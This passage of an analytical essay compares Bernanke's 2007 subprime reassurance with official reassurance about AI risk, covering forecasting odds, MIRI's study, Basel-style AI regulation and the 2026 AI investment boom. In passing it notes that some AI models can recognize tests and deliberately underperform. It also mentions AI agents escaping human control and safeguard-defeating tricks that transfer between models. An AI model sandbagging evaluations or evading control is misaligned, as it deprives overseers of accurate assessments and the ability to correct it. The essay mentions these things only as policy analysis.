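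Baker rejects this division. He argues that anyone who recognized the bubble should have expected severe financial damage, because families and banks had borrowed so much against houses. The Lehman figures partly support him, since large losses on subprime bonds did follow almost mechanically from a fall in house prices. But the panic also depended on who held the bonds and how those holders had borrowed, which could not be inferred from house prices. Baker's argument gives a stronger reason to have expected a severe recession than to have expected the collapse of Lehman Brothers and AIG.

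Many skeptics were also too optimistic. Caplan told friends from 2005 onward that house prices had "plateaued", and later thought this view was gloomier than Lehman's meltdown scenario. It actually matched Lehman's pessimistic scenario, which assumed flat prices and implied a loss of 11.1 percent, half of what investors came to expect.

In 2018, Bernanke acknowledged the warnings, citing Rajan, Shiller and his predecessor, Alan Greenspan. He said that economists had still failed to anticipate the "full nature and dimensions" of the crisis. That is true, but the Fed did not need to know which firms would fail, or in what order, to tell Congress that a loss of confidence among short-term lenders was one of the risks.

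The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann defend officials on broader grounds. They argue that severe crises are so rare that it is nearly impossible to identify one beforehand among the many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe crisis starts in one year out of fifty, and that a good forecaster warns of 80 percent of crises but also raises false alarms in 10 percent of quiet years. Over 500 years, there would be ten crises, eight of them with a warning, and 49 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. People remember Roubini because he was right and have mostly forgotten the forecasters who predicted collapses that never came.

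The same objection applies to successful investors. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager unrelated to the Treasury secretary, made $15 billion by buying protection against defaults on subprime securities, although he had never traded mortgages before. His success shows that an outsider could find enough information to make the bet, but not that a sensible official should have been sure of the result.

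But an alarm that is right one time in seven is still useful. A 14 percent chance of a severe crisis would justify a lot of precaution, as long as the precaution cost much less than the crisis. False alarms are a strong argument against drastic measures, such as raising interest rates enough to stop a housing boom, but a weak one against asking banks to hold more capital or finding out who would be in trouble if house prices fell by 20 percent.

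The two sides are closer on this than they sound. Foote and colleagues, who think economists cannot predict bubbles, conclude that officials should make housing finance robust enough to survive large swings in prices. Bernanke took a similar position in May 2013, in remarks quoted in Wrightson's *Bernanke, Ben* (2013). He addressed whether anyone can reliably identify systemic risks in advance by using his distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are "preexisting features of the financial system", so regulators can look for them without knowing what will set off the next crisis.

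Bernanke could therefore have made a better judgment in March 2007, though he could not have confidently predicted disaster. He could have said that subprime losses looked small, that they would be several times larger if house prices fell sharply, and that the Fed did not know how the firms holding the securities would fare if their lenders withdrew their funding.

### Whether a central banker can say so

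If Bernanke had said this to Congress, he might have frightened the lenders he was worried about. A public warning of a run can start one, so officials have an incentive to sound calmer than they are.

Bernanke later admitted to having done so once. About a week after Lehman's bankruptcy, he told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for the firm's failure, which suggested that the government had chosen to let it fail. In 2010 he said that the Fed had been unable to save Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral for a loan. He had not disclosed this in 2008 because he feared reducing confidence further while other firms were close to a run. *Bernanke rues Fed's subprime failure* (Barr, 2010) reported that he regretted the testimony because it fed what he called the "myth" that the Fed could have rescued the firm. Some commissioners doubted the new explanation. Angelides said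 that he had seen no documents from before the bankruptcy that discussed a legal bar or a shortage of collateral.

There is no sign of anything similar in March 2007, and the transcripts suggest the opposite. But listeners could not have known that at the time, and they had little reason to care whether an official had missed a danger or had seen it and kept quiet, because they would have heard the same words either way. They needed to know how often officials reassure the public when there is real danger, compared with how often they do so when there is none.

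Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis, and that the official would give reassurance in 95 percent of safe situations and 80 percent of dangerous ones. Reassurance should then lower the listener's estimate only to about 4 percent. A warning should raise it to about 17 percent, because warnings are rare and the official has reasons to avoid them. If the official instead reassured the public in only 20 percent of dangerous situations, reassurance would lower the estimate to about 1 percent. So even a sincere and well-informed speaker can provide weak evidence, if he would probably have said much the same before a disaster.

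It is uncertain how much harm a warning would have done in March 2007. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed said that month that the markets were not fully tested, and no run followed. Nor did one follow Bernanke's gloomier testimony in July. Officials can also make warnings routine by publishing estimates of how banks would fare in a bad recession, so that the public does not read each one as a sign of alarm. When the Fed did this in May 2009, the strain in bank lending eased. But by then the government had money from Congress to put capital into weak banks. In March 2007 it had no such fund, and the Fed could lend to investment banks only by using emergency powers, so officials would have had no remedy to offer alongside a frank statement about those banks' weaknesses.

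## How writers on AI risk use the episode, and how far the comparison holds

In 2013 Jonah Sinick and Luke Muehlhauser examined the 2008 crisis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. They wanted to know how well governments would handle the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their study is the fullest known attempt to draw a lesson about AI from the crisis. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that a historical case should largely share to be informative, and compares the crisis with each.

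| Feature of AGI | How the 2008 crisis compares |
|---|---|
| It may become a threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | Financial crises are unexpected almost by definition, though they happen with some regularity |
| The world may have very little experience of it | The crisis was new in its scale, in some ways, but not in kind |
| A good outcome may require difficult global coordination | Prevention needed difficult coordination too, but mainly within one country |
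| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Sinick had not looked deeply enough to judge |
| Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem | Officials had reputations to protect, but hardly anyone's life was at stake, and some key people in finance received large bonuses |
| A bad outcome would be a global disaster and a good one a global benefit | The crisis was much smaller, but closer in scale than the other risks Sinick had examined |

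The other cases mostly fitted worse. Even on the highest estimate, solar storms would do about $1.5 trillion of damage over fifty years, while the study put the cost of the financial crisis at about $13 trillion for Americans alone.

Sinick concluded that the decisions behind the crisis were a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI risk successfully. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet those people did not see the problem and prevent it. Sinick blamed this partly on overconfidence and neglect of tail risks, and gave the example of Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official in the 1990s. Summers and others ignored Brooksley Born, then head of the agency that regulates futures trading, when she warned about excessive leverage. Some risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so officials could assume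 that someone else would deal with them.

Sinick argued that anyone who expects AI to kill them has a reason to act even if doing so is nobody's job, while people who think the risk is small can leave it to others. Official reassurance could therefore do harm by weakening people's incentive to prepare.

The evidence behind the study is thin. Sinick relied on one book about the crisis, by former Fed vice chairman Alan Blinder, and the study describes the investigation as shallow. MIRI also had a stake in the answer, because its work matters more if governments are likely to cope badly. However, it had committed in advance to publishing the correspondence behind the findings.

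The study argues from the crisis and from ignored warnings, and does not mention Bernanke. His remark is famous, but no substantial work on AI risk appears to quote it and build an argument on it. The closest parallel is in CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an imaginary memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak. Its narrator recalls that two years earlier people were calling the trouble "contained" and "sector-specific". The memo concerns jobs and markets rather than human extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called it highly speculative fiction and reported that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, thought it ignored basic macroeconomics.

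Other writers use different parts of financial history. In an opinion article for PoliticsHome, a former film director recalled a bank executive who said in the 1980s that deregulation would "end in disaster", and used the crash of 2008 to argue for safeguards on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 to argue that people could lose control of AI suddenly after adopting it gradually. Firms had spent years handing trading over to algorithms, which then helped erase almost $1 trillion of share value in under half an hour, though prices soon rebounded.

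### Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings*

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who had both worked on the White House National Security Council, studied experts who foresaw disasters but failed to persuade anyone. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Open Road Media's description of the book lists the Great Recession among the disasters that such people predicted and AI among the threats they were warning of when the book came out. The chapter on the financial crisis is about someone who predicted Citigroup's near-collapse, and the AI chapter is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI.

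Clarke and Eddy offered 24 factors, which they called the "Cassandra coefficient", to help officials decide which warnings to take seriously. Garber's review for a defense journal, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), lists several of them. "Initial occurrence syndrome" is the habit of discounting an event because it has never happened before. In a "complexity mismatch", the people in charge lack the expertise to follow the evidence. The list also includes diffusion of responsibility, which Sinick stressed too. Clarke and Eddy did not claim that adding up the factors would give a reliable answer.

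A professional investor who reviewed the book doubted that the factors would help much. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, thousands of people as competent as the one who was right about Citigroup try to attract attention by warning that something is wrong with a company. The reviewer ignores most of them because the good warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. The reviewer also applied the factors to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a huge fraud, and found that they would have given those warnings somewhat low priority. Someone else might score the case differently, which is also a weakness in a guide meant to pick out true warnings.

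The chapter on AI overstated how far experts agreed. According to the reviewer, it claimed that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years, with AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability. The reviewer put the share at less than half.

### Borrowing the remedies

Writers can also learn from what regulators did after the crisis. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a conference paper from July, Mehta (2026) proposed adapting the bank rules known as Basel III to the most advanced AI systems. Before 2008, regulators mainly checked whether each bank was sound. The new rules also address weaknesses that many banks share, such as lending that grows too fast everywhere at once. Mehta argued that AI safety tests still mostly examine one model at a time, much as regulators examined banks before 2008. A trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's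 model may work on similar models elsewhere before any company's own review finds the problem.

The proposal covers systems that AI companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and mostly unregulated. Companies and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert teams with responses prepared in advance. Companies would also have to meet stricter safety requirements for riskier systems, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets.

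Mehta's main measure of risk multiplies the computing power used to train a model by how freely it can act and how many people and systems it can affect, with the last two scored from 0 to 1. If a company scores its model at 0.8 for freedom and 0.25 for reach, the result is 20 percent of the model's training compute. If the company then connects the model to more of its systems and reach rises to 0.5, the result doubles, although the model hasn't changed. This is close to Bernanke's distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities, because the measure counts the connections through which a failure could spread. An isolated model would otherwise score almost zero, so Mehta set a minimum reach for very capable models.

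Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model's internal workings counts five times as much as an hour using it from outside. Mehta described these weights as placeholders.

The paper reports no experiments, and Mehta acknowledged several limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but no equivalent accounts exist for what an AI system can do. Markets do not constantly reprice the risk that an AI company creates. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while lending booms take years. A central bank can lend in a panic, but nobody has a comparable way to stop a dangerous AI system once it has spread. Mehta accepted that the ratios might therefore give "false assurance", and answered that regulators should test and correct them in trials before relying on them. The history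 of finance supports that caution, since banks chose favorable assumptions to make their assets look less risky under the Basel rules, and before the crisis investors trusted high credit ratings on securities that later failed.

### The argument and the objections to it

These writers rarely set out the argument against official reassurance in full. It has four steps:

1. In 2007 well-informed officials sincerely judged that a danger was small.
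2. They were badly wrong.
3. The causes of their mistake are also present with AI.
4. Reassurance from officials about AI therefore deserves limited trust.

The first step is sound, though Bernanke hedged his judgment. The second is right about the outcome, although his later account of the possible subprime losses held up fairly well. People remember the case because he was wrong. Serious trouble with subprime adjustable-rate loans was just as common in early 2002, and it didn't cause a crisis. An official who predicted then that the damage would be contained would have been right, and nobody would quote the prediction today.

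People also forget many false alarms. Bayesian Investor mentions the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 and the prediction of growing famines from the 1970s onward. Officials who stayed calm about those famines had the better forecast. False alarms are hard to count, however, because people who act on a warning may later play down the danger it helped them avoid. Sinick looked at failures and at one possible success, in which governments may have acted surprisingly fast against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A fair test would need a long list of official reassurances, compiled without regard to how they turned out. Without one, the events of 2007 show that sincere and expert officials can make a large mistake, but not how often they do.

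The third step is stronger on some points than on others. AI regulation has gaps like those Bernanke later blamed. Mehta notes that the two federal bodies that would run the proposed clearinghouse have no power to require reports of AI incidents. The companies that know most about the systems also make money from building them. Some AI models can also recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, a problem the Fed did not face.

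But bank runs were an old and well-studied danger, while AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind these writers fear. This difference weakens the comparison without clearly favoring either side. If officials could miss a familiar kind of crisis, they might be even more likely to miss an unfamiliar one. On the other hand, someone who predicts an AI catastrophe has no past cases from which to estimate its probability, whereas the Fed could at least have looked for the conditions that had produced earlier runs.

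Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion is only about how much to trust reassurance. The earlier example used invented rates, with reassurance in 95 percent of cases that stay contained and 80 percent of those that spread. At those rates, hearing reassurance would affect listeners with different starting views as follows.

| Estimated risk beforehand | After reassurance | After a warning |
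|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.8 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 8.6 percent | 31 percent |
| 50 percent | 46 percent | 80 percent |

The listener who starts at 10 percent expects 10 of every 100 dangers to spread. Officials would give reassurance in 8 of those cases (80 percent of 10) and in 85.5 of the cases where the danger stays contained (95 percent of 90). After hearing reassurance, the listener's estimate is therefore 8 divided by 93.5, or 8.6 percent. Because reassurance slightly lowers the estimate, nobody should become more worried about AI merely because an official has said that it is safe. The listeners who started at 1 percent and 50 percent still disagree almost as much as before, and only evidence about AI itself could bring their estimates together.

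As in the earlier example, the result depends heavily on how often officials reassure the public before a disaster, and one famous mistake is not enough to show how often that happens.

### What officials said about AI in 2026

In the spring of 2007 the Fed chairman, the Treasury secretary and most housing specialists sounded fairly calm. Officials and experts have been much more divided about AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

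The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticized "alarmism without solutions" among AI leaders. But according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, the government also planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, and Bessent had discussed AI agents that escape human control with China's vice premier. He was therefore treating at least some of the dangers as real. He said that people at the AI companies had to accept responsibility for the risks, which makes prevention the job of companies that also have commercial reasons to move quickly.

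Trump's "hoax" remark is a poor parallel to Bernanke's testimony. Bernanke was an expert who gave a hedged forecast and a reason for it. A politician who opposes new rules might well call the danger a hoax whether or not it was real, so the remark is little evidence either way.

The larger difference is that many of the people who build AI are warning about its dangers. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. The heads of AIG and Citigroup, by contrast, said they had not known before the financial crisis about some of their own firms' most dangerous obligations. The first step of the argument, that the best-informed people are calm, therefore does not describe AI in 2026.

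Warnings from developers need the same scrutiny as reassurance from officials, since a company might have other reasons to describe its product as dangerously powerful. Suppose developers would issue such warnings 80 percent of the time when the danger was real and 40 percent of the time when it was not. A warning would then raise a 10 percent estimate of the danger to about 18 percent. That is a larger change than the reassurance in the table produced, but it is far from proof.

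The Fed has also changed its approach. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, was on its board when Bernanke testified in 2007. On November 16, 2026, he said that Fed staff had begun to work through possible effects of AI, which he described as "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He mentioned widespread unemployment and said that the Fed was thinking especially about critical infrastructure, because AI also helps people who want to attack it. He also described a fall in share prices that leads to an economic slowdown. Bernanke's list of risks in March 2007 included no comparable disruption in financial markets.

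Warsh's scenarios concern the economy, and planning for a recession does not mean that the Fed expects AI to threaten human survival. An official can also discuss risks at length and still leave out one that others consider important. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that Warsh did not mention inflation in his speech, although many of his colleagues blamed data center construction for faster price rises.

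### A crash in AI investment

People also often compare AI with 2008 because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and investors could lose a great deal of money if the revenue disappoints. Evidence about this financial risk is little help in judging the risk from dangerous AI systems, or the reverse, since investors could lose money even if AI never harmed anyone directly, and a dangerous system could appear while its investors were doing very well.

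In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called the parallels with 2008 "striking" and said the AI industry would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending, compared with $20 billion in 2025. She also argued that complicated loans hide who would bear the losses, so one failure could make everyone rush to withdraw. According to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as 2008 did. It was concerned about chipmakers investing in AI companies that then buy their chips.

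Some officials have been more reassuring. Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Fed's vice chairman, Philip Jefferson, said the AI boom lacked the hallmarks of the dot-com bubble, though he and a colleague promised to monitor the risks. In April 2026 Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was asked about private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks. AI companies are among its many users. "At least as of now, it is not a systemic risk", he said. The qualification resembles Bernanke's "at this juncture". Axios' *Private credit risk?* (2026) set the remark beside one from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who recalled people saying before 2008 that the subprime trouble was isolated.

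On November 28, the economist Jason Furman made a more detailed case for calm in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman 2026), arguing that the most reassuring thing about the financial system was how nervous everyone was about it. In 2006 many people worried about house prices, but few worried about the top-rated mortgage securities that firms used as collateral for overnight loans. The crisis came from the assets that people considered safe. Lenders to the riskier AI companies, by contrast, already demand high returns. Bonds of CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, yielded about 15 percent.

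Furman also pointed to lower leverage. The firms that held risky mortgage assets had often borrowed thirty or forty times their own capital. Many private credit funds borrow about $1 for each dollar of capital, which gives them about $2 of assets. If prices fell by 3 percent, such a fund would have to sell 6 cents of assets per dollar of starting capital to return to its original leverage, compared with $26.10 for the firm with $30 of assets in the earlier example. The funds' debts also come due closer to when their loans do. Slok (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, likewise argued that pension funds and insurers are financing much of the boom with money that investors cannot withdraw overnight.

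These are better grounds than Bernanke gave in March 2007, because they concern how losses would spread as well as their size. They could still prove wrong. Furman acknowledged that the danger might lie somewhere his models could not capture, and that borrowing was growing. The five largest AI spenders financed about 9 percent of their investment with new debt in 2024, and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Nervous investors can also be worried about the wrong thing, as those who worried only about house prices in 2006 were.

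Furman's reasoning does not easily apply to the danger of AI itself. When lenders are worried, they charge more and lend less, which limits the damage if a borrower fails. AI developers can keep building even when they are worried, and no market automatically raises their costs as the danger to everyone else grows.
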